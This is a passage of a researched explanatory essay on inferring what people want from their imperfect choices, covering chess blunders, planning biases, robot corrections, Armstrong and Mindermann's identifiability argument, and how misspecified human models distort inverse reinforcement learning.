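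Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that people prefer streets that point towards their destination. In their model, each stretch of street has a score equal to its length multiplied by its angle away from the destination, and people prefer routes with lower total scores. In one example, a 938-metre route scores 400 and a 935-metre route scores 516, because the longer route stays closer to the right direction. The model explained 68% of walks between points 150 metres apart better than random misjudgement did, but only 53% of walks between points one kilometre apart. People may pay more attention to distance on longer walks, where a detour adds more walking.

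### Chess endgames

Drivers and pedestrians may have reasons for their routes that GPS data don't show. In chess the goal is known, and computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces, so a researcher can tell for certain whether a move was a mistake. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result achievable with perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. They examined 24.6 million of these solved positions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players.

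The results roughly fit a simple rule: amateurs were about 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and the top players about 100 times as likely. If half of the available moves are blunders, the rule implies that amateurs blunder about 6% of the time and top players about 1%. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%.

In chess, the position often mattered more than the player's skill. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when nine-tenths of the possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when three-tenths were. In a sample where half the moves played were blunders, so that guessing would be 50% accurate, Anderson and colleagues identified the blunders with 75% accuracy from features of the position alone. Accuracy was 55% using the players' ratings and 53% using the time left on the clock.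 This is consistent with noisy rationality, since a person with a fixed β also errs more often when there are more bad options.

In several common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. This doesn't fit that model, because if skill simply meant a higher β, better players would make fewer mistakes in every position. The players in these positions had a forced win and so few pieces on the board that they couldn't lose, so they weren't giving up the win for some later advantage.

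### Planning several moves ahead

A laboratory task can show where people's planning fails. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had participants move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons, in sequences of two to eight moves. Each move gained or lost a known number of points, and the optimal sequence had the highest total. For one group of participants, a few moves lost 70 points but allowed a later gain of 140, so the optimal sequence often included a large loss.

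People accepted a large loss to reach a later gain when the whole plan was short. When the same sequence of moves came at the end of a longer plan, they tended to avoid it and missed the gain. Huys and colleagues attribute this to pruning, in which people imagining a sequence of moves stop at a large loss and never consider what lies beyond it. A model that always evaluated the full plan gave the higher value to the chosen action 77% of the time. The best model, which included pruning and an attraction to boxes that had led to gains in the past, did so 91% of the time.

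That attraction caused a much simpler mistake. One move lost 20 points but usually led to the large gain on the next turn. With only one move left, participants could not reach that gain, and the other button would have earned them 20 points. They still made the losing move about 40% of the time.

### Corrections to a robot

The closest measurements to the joystick example come from people who corrected a robot as it learned. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated arm in three tasks. Participants could take over with a hand controller whenever the arm was failing or making too little progress. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used it as the standard of optimal behaviour. They then scored each human action as

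suboptimality = steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

where both counts assume optimal behaviour from then on. An optimal action scores 1. The reference policy scored 1.00 by definition. When people demonstrated a task from start to finish, their actions averaged 1.91, and when they corrected the robot, they averaged 3.16. In 30.1% of the corrections, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took over.

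Each score covers one action, and a wasted step raises it more near the goal, so the scores don't show that people took three times as long as necessary. Losing two steps when the goal is one step away gives a score of 3, while losing two steps when it is 50 steps away gives 1.04. The scores also depend on a learned estimate of action values, which may be wrong in places, and the controller and the two camera views may account for some of the clumsiness.

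Some of the gap between people's choices and optimal ones may not be error. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often chose a different way to do the task from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Even poor corrections can improve on what the robot was doing. The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Designers should worry about the remaining 30% to 48%, because a robot that treats every correction as optimal will learn from those too.

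People also took over when the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, rather than in response to a single bad action. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, so a takeover is poor evidence that its last action was wrong.

### Random slips and recurring errors

For a machine that learns from behaviour, whether errors recur in the same direction can matter more than how large they are. Suppose someone who wants the cup pushes the joystick the wrong way 20% of the time, at random. A machine that goes by the majority of nine pushes will pick the wrong goal about 2% of the time. Watching for longer reduces that figure, but it doesn't help if the person has mixed up the two sides and consistently pushes the wrong way.

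Models of noisy rationality account only for random mistakes. With two options, they never give the worse one a probability above one half, so the option a person chooses most often over many repetitions is the one they value more. Answers to Kahneman and Tversky's questions break this rule if people judge options by final amounts, because most people choose the certain option under one description and the gamble under another that offers the same final amounts. More data would not settle which choice reflects their true preference.

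The pedestrian study also suggests that people have a recurring error, or at least a recurring habit, of favouring streets that point towards their destination. Bongiorno and colleagues found that routes differed between the outward and return journeys even when they combined many people's routes. One person's routes could differ without this bias if the person picked a route at random in each direction and kept using it, but such accidents should cancel out across many people.

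The wasted last move in Huys and colleagues' task is a less obvious case, because people made it less than half the time. A low β could produce that rate if it were the only behaviour to explain. But the same people moved to the same box 90% of the time when the large gain was still within reach, and the last moves that Huys and colleagues observed differed significantly from the predictions of a model with pruning and noisy choice. Whether a mistake can be treated as a random slip may therefore depend on how many other choices the same model has to fit.

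### Errors that may be worth making

Some economists and psychologists would object that many of these choices aren't mistakes once we account for preferences that researchers don't measure and for the effort of thinking, which the defence of noisy rationality also counts.

A choice that looks suboptimal sometimes reflects a preference rather than an error. *Implicit GPS-based bicycle route choice model* compares cyclists' routes in Lyon with the shortest paths and finds that cyclists go out of their way to use certain roads, such as a bank of the Rhône that is closed to cars. Zhu and Levinson could not tell whether a driver had misjudged the traffic, liked a particular road or made a stop of five minutes or less, such as to drop off a child, which their method could not detect.

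There is also good evidence about how much effort people put into planning. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), participants seem to have planned only as far ahead as they needed to. The study gave 65 people up to 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle asked for a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. People could solve some puzzles by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The study compared people's first attempts with eight computer planners that looked ahead by different amounts. In each group of puzzles, the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve them matched people best.

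*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* found a similar trade-off in a faster task, where participants touched a chain of scrolling disks to collect points. Those who looked further ahead revised their plans less often, as if the total amount of computation they could do were fixed. The pedestrians' habit may save effort too. Carlo Ratti, the senior author of the pedestrian study, argues in MIT's *How the brain navigates cities* that heading toward the destination gives a nearly shortest path and takes very little computation.

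In its general form, though, the objection is too easy to make, because a theorist can justify any choice by assuming a suitable penalty or preference. It becomes testable when the assumed penalty predicts how behaviour should change. If people prune their plans because the effort saved is worth more than the points given up, they should prune less when it means giving up more points. Huys and colleagues varied the number of points at stake. Participants who faced losses of 140 points gave up nothing by pruning, since an equally good plan always avoided the loss. Those who faced losses of 70 gave up many points by pruning. Yet after allowing for extra parameters, a model that let the groups differ explained the choices no better than one that treated them alike. Working out when to prune may also take effort, which could explain this result, but that explanation is less convincing for the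 last-move mistake, where participants only had to compare a loss of 20 with a gain of 20, both shown on the screen.

In three-minute amateur chess games, players blundered much more often in their last ten seconds, so lack of time clearly causes errors. With more than about ten seconds left, the blunder rate hardly depended on the time remaining. Players also blundered more on moves they had spent longer on, presumably because they found those moves difficult. More time would have prevented some of their mistakes, but probably not most of them.

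Which version of the objection is right affects whether a machine should help. An action can be the best a person could do with limited effort and still be worth correcting. A driver who misses the fastest route because finding it takes too much thought could use a suggestion, since the machine can do the search instead, but the cyclist on the river bank has no use for one.

### What observers assume

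People who watch others choose seem to allow for less error than these results warrant. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017) in which participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between bundles of sweets. They ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when it is the only option. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that applies Bayes' rule to noisily rational choice. When the bundles contained electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was at least 0.90.

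The result shows that people reason about preferences much as a standard goal-inference program does. They may still think others sometimes err, because the model itself allows for some noise and nothing in the task suggested a mistake. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2006 study that tested this more directly by having people predict how others would choose between gambles. Their predictions were closer to expected value than their own choices were. They expected others to avoid or seek risks in the same situations as they did themselves, but less strongly.

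People asked to look for mistakes can find them to some extent. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 chess enthusiasts pairs of positions and asked in which one the player had blundered. The enthusiasts were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for a program that relied mainly on the proportion of bad moves.

Language models also overestimate how rationally people choose, according to Liu and colleagues. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict what people would choose in the choices13k problems. When the model reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the option with the higher expected value, but at only 0.61 with people's actual choices. An assistant that relied on such predictions would make the same mistake. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what humans had chosen.

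GPT-4o did much better at matching people's judgements of one another. In the task with sweets, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. Asking people whether a machine's inferences seem sensible is therefore an unreliable test, because the machine and its judges can agree through sharing the same overly generous assumption.

Liu and colleagues ran the preference experiments in 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. More recent studies mostly look at what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models which reason before answering are consistently more rational than others, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* reports that leading reasoning models come close to maximising expected value in gambles. GPT-4o's own choices were also close to expected value, with a correlation of 0.90, and it overestimated people's rationality. It's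 reasonable to suspect that newer reasoning models do too, but their own choices can't confirm it, because a model may use prospect theory to predict people's choices without following it in its own.

Newer models don't depart from rationality in the ways people do either. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard product and a more expensive one. Describing the purchase as a treat rather than a routine replacement made all of them more likely to choose the expensive product, as it does with people. According to the theory they tested, people do this because they pay more attention to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the model and description combinations they could analyse showed both changes. A model can therefore show the same bias as people for different reasons, and may not predict what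 a person will do when prices change.

Strategic games add another difficulty because a player's best move depends on how others will play. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six language models in rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma experiments designed for people. It concludes that the models need to get better at modelling their opponents before they can adapt as well as humans do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) studied a game in which players name a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Participants expected language models to play rationally and cooperatively. People who expect this of an assistant may choose differently when it is involved, so errors measured in people acting alone may not match the errors they make with an assistant.

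## Whether goals and mistakes can be told apart from behaviour

Researchers can identify a chess blunder because they know that the player wants to win. In the studies of gambling, driving and planning, researchers also began by choosing a standard to judge people's actions against. A machine inferring someone's goal has no such standard. It has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it from the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine cannot determine both from behaviour alone, however much of it the machine observes.

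### One behaviour, several explanations

Their argument assumes that behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. Noisy rationality with a particular β is one planner, and always choosing the worst action is another. The machine can observe the policy, but not the reward function or the planner.

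The next premise is that many combinations produce the same policy. Suppose the person in the joystick example keeps pushing left, towards the cup. At least three explanations fit:

- The person wants the cup and steers competently.
- The person wants the bottle and reliably steers the wrong way.
- The person wants neither and has a habit of pushing left.

A helpful machine would move the arm to the cup in the first case and to the bottle in the second. In the third, it would have no reason to move the arm.

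More pushes to the left would not help the machine choose between the three explanations. If a push to the left has a probability of 0.9 under each explanation, Bayes' rule multiplies all three beliefs by 0.9, and rescaling them to sum to 1 cancels the change. A machine that starts with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 will still have those probabilities after a thousand pushes.

Observing the person after the objects have moved helps only a little. Suppose someone swaps the cup and the bottle, and the person now pushes right instead of left. This rules out a simple habit of pushing left, but the person could still be competent and want the cup, or want the bottle and steer the wrong way. They could also have a more elaborate habit of pushing towards wherever the cup is.

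Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. They assume that the machine is given what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

The machine can't avoid the problem by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. In the joystick example, turning towards the wrong object loses 2 points. Going straight loses 1 point whichever object the person wants, and no other choice has a smaller worst-case loss.

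### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists choose between theories that fit the same data partly by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a machine could not use this method to rule out explanations most people would find far-fetched, such as that a person always steers the wrong way. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

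An explanation of someone's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the person's policy. A programmer can get close to this minimum by adding a few instructions to that program. One way is to set all rewards to zero and have the planner follow the policy regardless, like the person with a habit. Another is to give a point for whatever the policy does and have the planner collect points. This resembles the competent person, but if the person makes mistakes, every mistake counts as something they wanted. Reversing the signs, so that the person loses a point for everything they do and the planner seeks losses, works equally well.

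Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so picking one view adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from biases, despite long efforts in philosophy and economics. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that these arguments are mostly qualitative and state the result as a conjecture.

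This is the weakest part of the case. A reasonable explanation of human behaviour may be long, but the behaviour is complicated too. The argument depends on whether the explanation is longer than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. If people do have goals and a fallible way of pursuing them, a description of both might be the shortest such program. The point about added information applies to any theory that goes beyond its data. By the same reasoning, physicists could not use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions.

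The problem of reversed signs remains even if that part fails. In the joystick example, reversing the signs of the action values for wanting the cup and subtracting 2 points from each gives the values for wanting the bottle. "Choose the highest value" and "choose the lowest value" are about equally short instructions, so simplicity gives the machine little reason to infer that the person is competent and wants the cup rather than incompetent and wants the bottle. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not help either, because the person with a habit has the simplest possible reward function.

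They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, though they consider it too strong. Their argument leaves open whether a much weaker one would be enough.

### Mistakes and preferences in economics

Economists have traditionally judged what is good for people from what they choose, assuming they choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that this can fail even if people are perfectly rational. Their extreme example is someone who always chooses cake over a painful death. These choices can't rule out that the person would be happiest if death were the only option, because well-being may depend on the options available as well as on the outcome. Offering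 the person a choice couldn't test this, because death would then no longer be the only option.

Common sense deals with that case, but others are less clear. Someone who shares money whenever they can may enjoy sharing, or may do it to avoid guilt and wish they had never had the opportunity. In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin prove that any pattern of rational choices, even one observed with unlimited data, is consistent with any situation being the best one for the person.

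*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) argues that economists need assumptions beyond the choices they observe anyway, so they can replace perfect rationality with weaker assumptions that allow for mistakes. In its method, researchers first find bets in which it is obvious what the person wants, so that their choices reveal what they believe. The researchers compare those beliefs with the true probabilities, then use any mistake they find to interpret choices in which the preference is less obvious.

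For example, someone sees a fair coin land heads three times, then chooses between two bets on the next flip. One pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. They take the second, although its average payout is $102.50 rather than $105. After three tails, they make the opposite mistake. If they only want more money, they must believe that the side that hasn't come up is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

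After three heads, the same person is offered two bets on the next toss. The first gives four apples for heads and four oranges for tails, and the second gives five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. They choose the first. Because they expect tails, they are giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges instead of apples, so they must like oranges more. Someone who knew that both sides were equally likely and wanted more fruit would have chosen the second bet. The researcher can therefore infer the preference for oranges only by recognising that the person mistakenly expects tails.

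This conclusion assumes that the person's desire for money does not depend on how the coin lands. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a theorist could always describe the behaviour as rational by supposing that the person enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They reject such theories as implausible and of little use for predicting other behaviour. So they accept that many combinations of preferences and mistakes fit the same behaviour, but not that all of them deserve serious consideration. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they are making a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

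### What remains unknown about a rational person

Some uncertainty about the person's goal would remain even if the machine knew exactly how the person made choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people maximise a reward function, but more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour.

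Noisy rationality depends only on the differences between action values, so adding 5 points to every action in a situation changes nothing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result. Two reward functions lead to the same noisily rational behaviour exactly when they are related by

new reward(s, a) = old reward(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ(next state)

where Φ assigns any number to each state and γ is the discount factor.

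Someone walks from a bedroom through a hall to a kitchen. One reward function gives 10 points for entering the kitchen. Another gives 4 points for entering the hall and 6 for going on to the kitchen, and takes away 4 for going back to the bedroom. Without discounting, both functions lead to the same behaviour. But if a builder adds a door from the bedroom straight to the kitchen, a machine that has learned to give 6 points for entering the kitchen, as in the second function, will still send the person through the hall, because that route earns 10 points and the direct one earns only 6.

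This ambiguity is less serious than not knowing whether someone steers the wrong way, because both reward functions lead to the same advice as long as the rooms stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity remains even with infinite data, and analyses how much it matters for different uses of the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing an optimal person in enough different environments can remove the ambiguity that matters. However, observing someone in any number of environments would not show whether they are competent or get everything backwards.

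The inferred reward function also doesn't show that the machine used the wrong planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't choose the way the model assumes, the calculation still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs.

### Learning people's biases from data

A machine might avoid the risk of assuming the wrong bias by learning people's biases along with their goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people moving through small grids. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how the simulated people planned, then searched for the rewards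 that best explained the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues had to rule out some planners to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the machine knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. When they assumed the person was close to optimal, they trained the network to plan optimally before adjusting it to fit the observed behaviour.

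They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

| What the machine assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| It knows the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Only that planning is similar across tasks | 2.6% |

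Learning the biases worked better than assuming optimality or noisy rationality, but only with one of the two extra assumptions. With neither, the method learned almost nothing about what people wanted and did far worse than assuming that people are optimal. Yet it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from optimal planning. A designer who chose between these two versions by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worse at inferring goals.

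Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successful versions too, because the neural network planned imprecisely. An exact planner scored 98.1% on optimal people, while the learned planners scored about 87%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic for noisy people, because the exact planner failed almost completely on some of them, which lowered its average across all types to 71.9%. But the experiment used only simulated people with a few known biases, and most of them were close to optimal, as the method assumed.

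### Other evidence about what people want

A machine need not infer the goal and the planner together if it can watch the person do a task whose goal it already knows. Suppose the person is asked to fetch a cup on their left, and they push right. The machine learns that they have mixed up the two sides, and it can interpret their later pushes correctly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used this approach in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to learn people's false beliefs about how controls work. They warn that one task is not enough, because someone who believed that every action led straight to the target might do anything. They therefore used several tasks, or assumed that people's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

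The approach can work with little data if the designer already knows what kind of mistake to look for. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) inferred the memory limits of simulated people from fewer than 100 steps, but they gave the program the layout of the task and the way memories fade. For any such test to work, the person must also accept the assigned goal and make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Shah and colleagues call their version of that last assumption strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

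The machine could also ask the person what their goal is. But an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always steers the wrong way might also always say the wrong word. Asking helps if we assume that people usually mean what they say, which means treating some possible planners as implausible. That assumption is safe for questions about cups, but less safe for questions about people's deeper values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported.

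Self-reports can still reveal things that choices cannot, such as whether someone who shares would rather not have had the chance to. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, combine self-reports with choices to measure well-being when choosing itself causes guilt or pride. They find that methods based on choices alone give the wrong answer, even when people can choose which options they will have.

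People sometimes reveal a mistake by correcting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider choices that broke those rules, and many changed them to follow the rules. This is good evidence that the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. It counts against the premise that any planner is acceptable, provided that we trust the revised choices more than the original ones.

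It isn't always safe to assume that a person's actions are optimal. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and then asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she gave in to a temptation she had wanted to resist. Her change of mind shows that one of the choices was a mistake, but researchers would need other evidence to tell which one.

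A machine that could observe how a person reaches a decision would not have to rely on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has a stronger one. She makes the same call for different reasons, which her decision process would reveal. To use this method on a person, however, a researcher would need to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

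People manage to judge what others want without any of this, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. Anyone who appeals to shared psychology therefore accepts their argument and supplies the assumption they say is missing. A machine could learn that assumption from people's judgements, much as GPT-4o came close to matching how people ranked others' preferences for sweets. But it would also learn the faults in those judgements, such as expecting others to be more rational than they are. People's judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

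A more radical objection is that people may not have a stable reward function behind their mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. The objection denies the premise that behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, but it doesn't make the machine's job easier. When people accept a gamble under one description and refuse it under another with the same final amounts, there may be no fact about which choice was the mistake.

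## What a wrong model of the person costs

No simple assumption about how people choose will be exactly right. Some wrong assumptions hardly matter, but others can lead the machine to the opposite of what the person wants, even when they predict the person's actions almost perfectly.

### Errors that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard human models can tolerate. They consider a machine with unlimited data that finds a reward function that perfectly explains the person's behaviour under the machine's mistaken model. The mistake is harmless if that reward function has the same best policies as the true one. Under a stricter test, it must rank all policies in the same order.

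| The machine assumes | It learns the best policies if | It ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | the person takes every optimal action and no others | (no guarantee) |
| Noisy rationality | the person's most frequent actions are always the best ones | the person is noisily rational, with any β |

Noisy rationality therefore tolerates quite a lot of error, unlike strict optimality, which tolerates none. Suppose someone who wants the cup pushes left 50% of the time, straight ahead 45% and right 5%. No value of β produces those figures from the action values in the joystick example, but left is still the most common push, so the machine correctly infers that left is best. But if it assumes a β of 1, it infers that going straight is only 0.1 points worse than left, when it is actually 1 point worse.

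A wrong β alone doesn't change the ranking, because it only rescales the inferred rewards; assuming a β four times too high, for example, divides them all by four. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point, and finds that rewards learned from a slightly mistaken person carry over to new settings about as well as that person's own behaviour does.

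The scale still matters when the machine weighs the person's reward against something else. If β is really 0.25 and the machine assumes 1, it will estimate a 2-point loss from a wrong turn as half a point. If interrupting the person carries a 1-point penalty, the machine will then ignore a mistake it should correct.

### Small errors with large effects

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of where actions lead. Say someone can have a snack worth 9.5 points now or a meal worth 10 points in an hour, and discounts rewards by 10% an hour. The meal is worth 9 points to them now, so they favour the snack by half a point. A machine that is given the value of the snack but assumes a discount of 1% will infer from this half-point preference that the meal is worth about 9.1 points. It will then serve the snack even when both are ready at once and the person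 would prefer the meal.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor can still give very wrong results. Skalse and Abate had expected otherwise in their first paper. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies identically, 0.5 means they are more or less unrelated, and 1 means they rank policies in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can reach 0.5. A small error in the predicted probabilities of actions can push it close to 1.

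Suppose a person using a simplified joystick can only push left or right, and prefers the cup on the left to the bottle by 0.1 points. At β = 1, they should push left 52.5% of the time. If a habit missing from the machine's model lowers this to 47.5%, the machine infers that they prefer the bottle by 0.1 points. For someone who prefers the cup by 2 points, a drop of the same five percentage points lowers the share of left pushes from 88% to 83%. The machine then infers a preference of only 1.6 points, but still moves to the cup.

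The reversal seems harmless in the first case, because the person barely cares which object they get. The distance measure doesn't reflect this because it disregards the scale of the rewards. But the machine can't distinguish this person from someone who strongly prefers the cup and has very poor control of the joystick. With a preference of 2 points and a β of 0.05, the second person also pushes left 52.5% of the time, and loses 2 points from the reversal.

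These are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate point out that a single pair of badly matched reward functions can break a guarantee, even if the inference works for most others. Ruling out some reward functions in advance could restore the guarantee, provided the true one is not among them.

### When better models give better inferences

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. For example, a person who wants the cup might be using a joystick that can point in any direction, and have an irresistible habit of pushing it at one exact angle to the right. The range of angles is so narrow that the habit barely changes their overall behaviour. But if the machine has recorded only a push at that angle, it will infer that they want the bottle. Hong and colleagues prove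 that such a habit can cause a very large error in any task with continuous actions, however close the machine's model of the person is to the truth. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the habit has to coincide with the actions that the machine recorded.

Under two conditions, they prove that the error has a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

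The divergence is the relative entropy between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant c measures how sharply the actions distinguish between similar rewards.

The first condition is that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate it. The second, strong log-concavity, means roughly that once raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely. For example, if you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't switch you to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a small grid where near-optimal behaviour violates this second condition. Going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up is evidence for both a low value and a high one.

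Hong and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the possible reward error shrinks along with the error in the discount factor. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's result, and the difference lies mainly in what the machine has to learn. Hong and colleagues estimate a few unknown numbers in a reward function whose form the machine already knows, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. A robot choosing between a cup and a bottle is closer to Hong and colleagues' case, and a machine trying to learn someone's values in general is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

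Even in the first situation, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. In a task with five actions, rewards of up to 3 points and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500. By comparison, the five-point error in the joystick example with the 2-point preference is a divergence of about 0.01.

Hong and colleagues also say that if the conditions hold, improving the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. But they prove only that the maximum error falls, so the actual error can still rise. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people better but infer their goals worse, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

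In simple tasks, the experiments support the hopeful view that a small error in the model of the person causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the machine had to infer the pad's position. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then mixed it in increasing proportions into a model of near-optimal play. The machine located the pad more accurately as the share of the imitation policy grew, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the result. However, the machine had only one number to learn, and every change moved its model of the players directly towards the correct model. Designers who don't know the correct model can't be sure that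 their changes will bring them closer to it.

### What mistakes can reveal

Irrational behaviour can be better evidence of what someone wants than optimal behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove this with a choice between two actions. The first earns θ points, where θ is a positive whole number that the machine doesn't know, and the second earns nothing. An optimal person always picks the first, so the machine learns nothing about θ. A noisily rational person picks the second with probability 1/(1 + exp(βθ)). At β = 1, they do so 27% of the time if θ is 1, 12% if it is 2 and 5% if it is 3, so the machine can work out θ from how often they make the mistake.

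The machine can infer θ from the person's error rate only if it knows β. An error rate of 12% fits θ = 2 with β = 1 and θ = 1 with β = 2 equally well.

Systematic mistakes can be informative too. Suppose someone walking to a restaurant worth 4 points passes a snack bar worth either 1 point or −1 to them. An optimal person walks past either way. A short-sighted person, who doesn't think as far ahead as the restaurant, stops only if they like the snack bar. A machine that correctly models them as short-sighted can therefore infer their taste from a single walk. If they stop, a machine that treats the stop as a random slip, with β = 1, assigns an 88% probability to their liking the snack bar.

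The second machine does much worse if it also considers a third possibility, that the person loves the snack bar and values it at 5 points. Say the true value is 1 and the machine starts with a probability of one third for each value. A machine that accounted for the short-sightedness would rule out −1 and give the other two values equal probability. The second machine assumes noise instead, so it gives 5 points a probability of 93% and the true value only 6%, which is less than the one third it would have kept by ignoring the person's behaviour.

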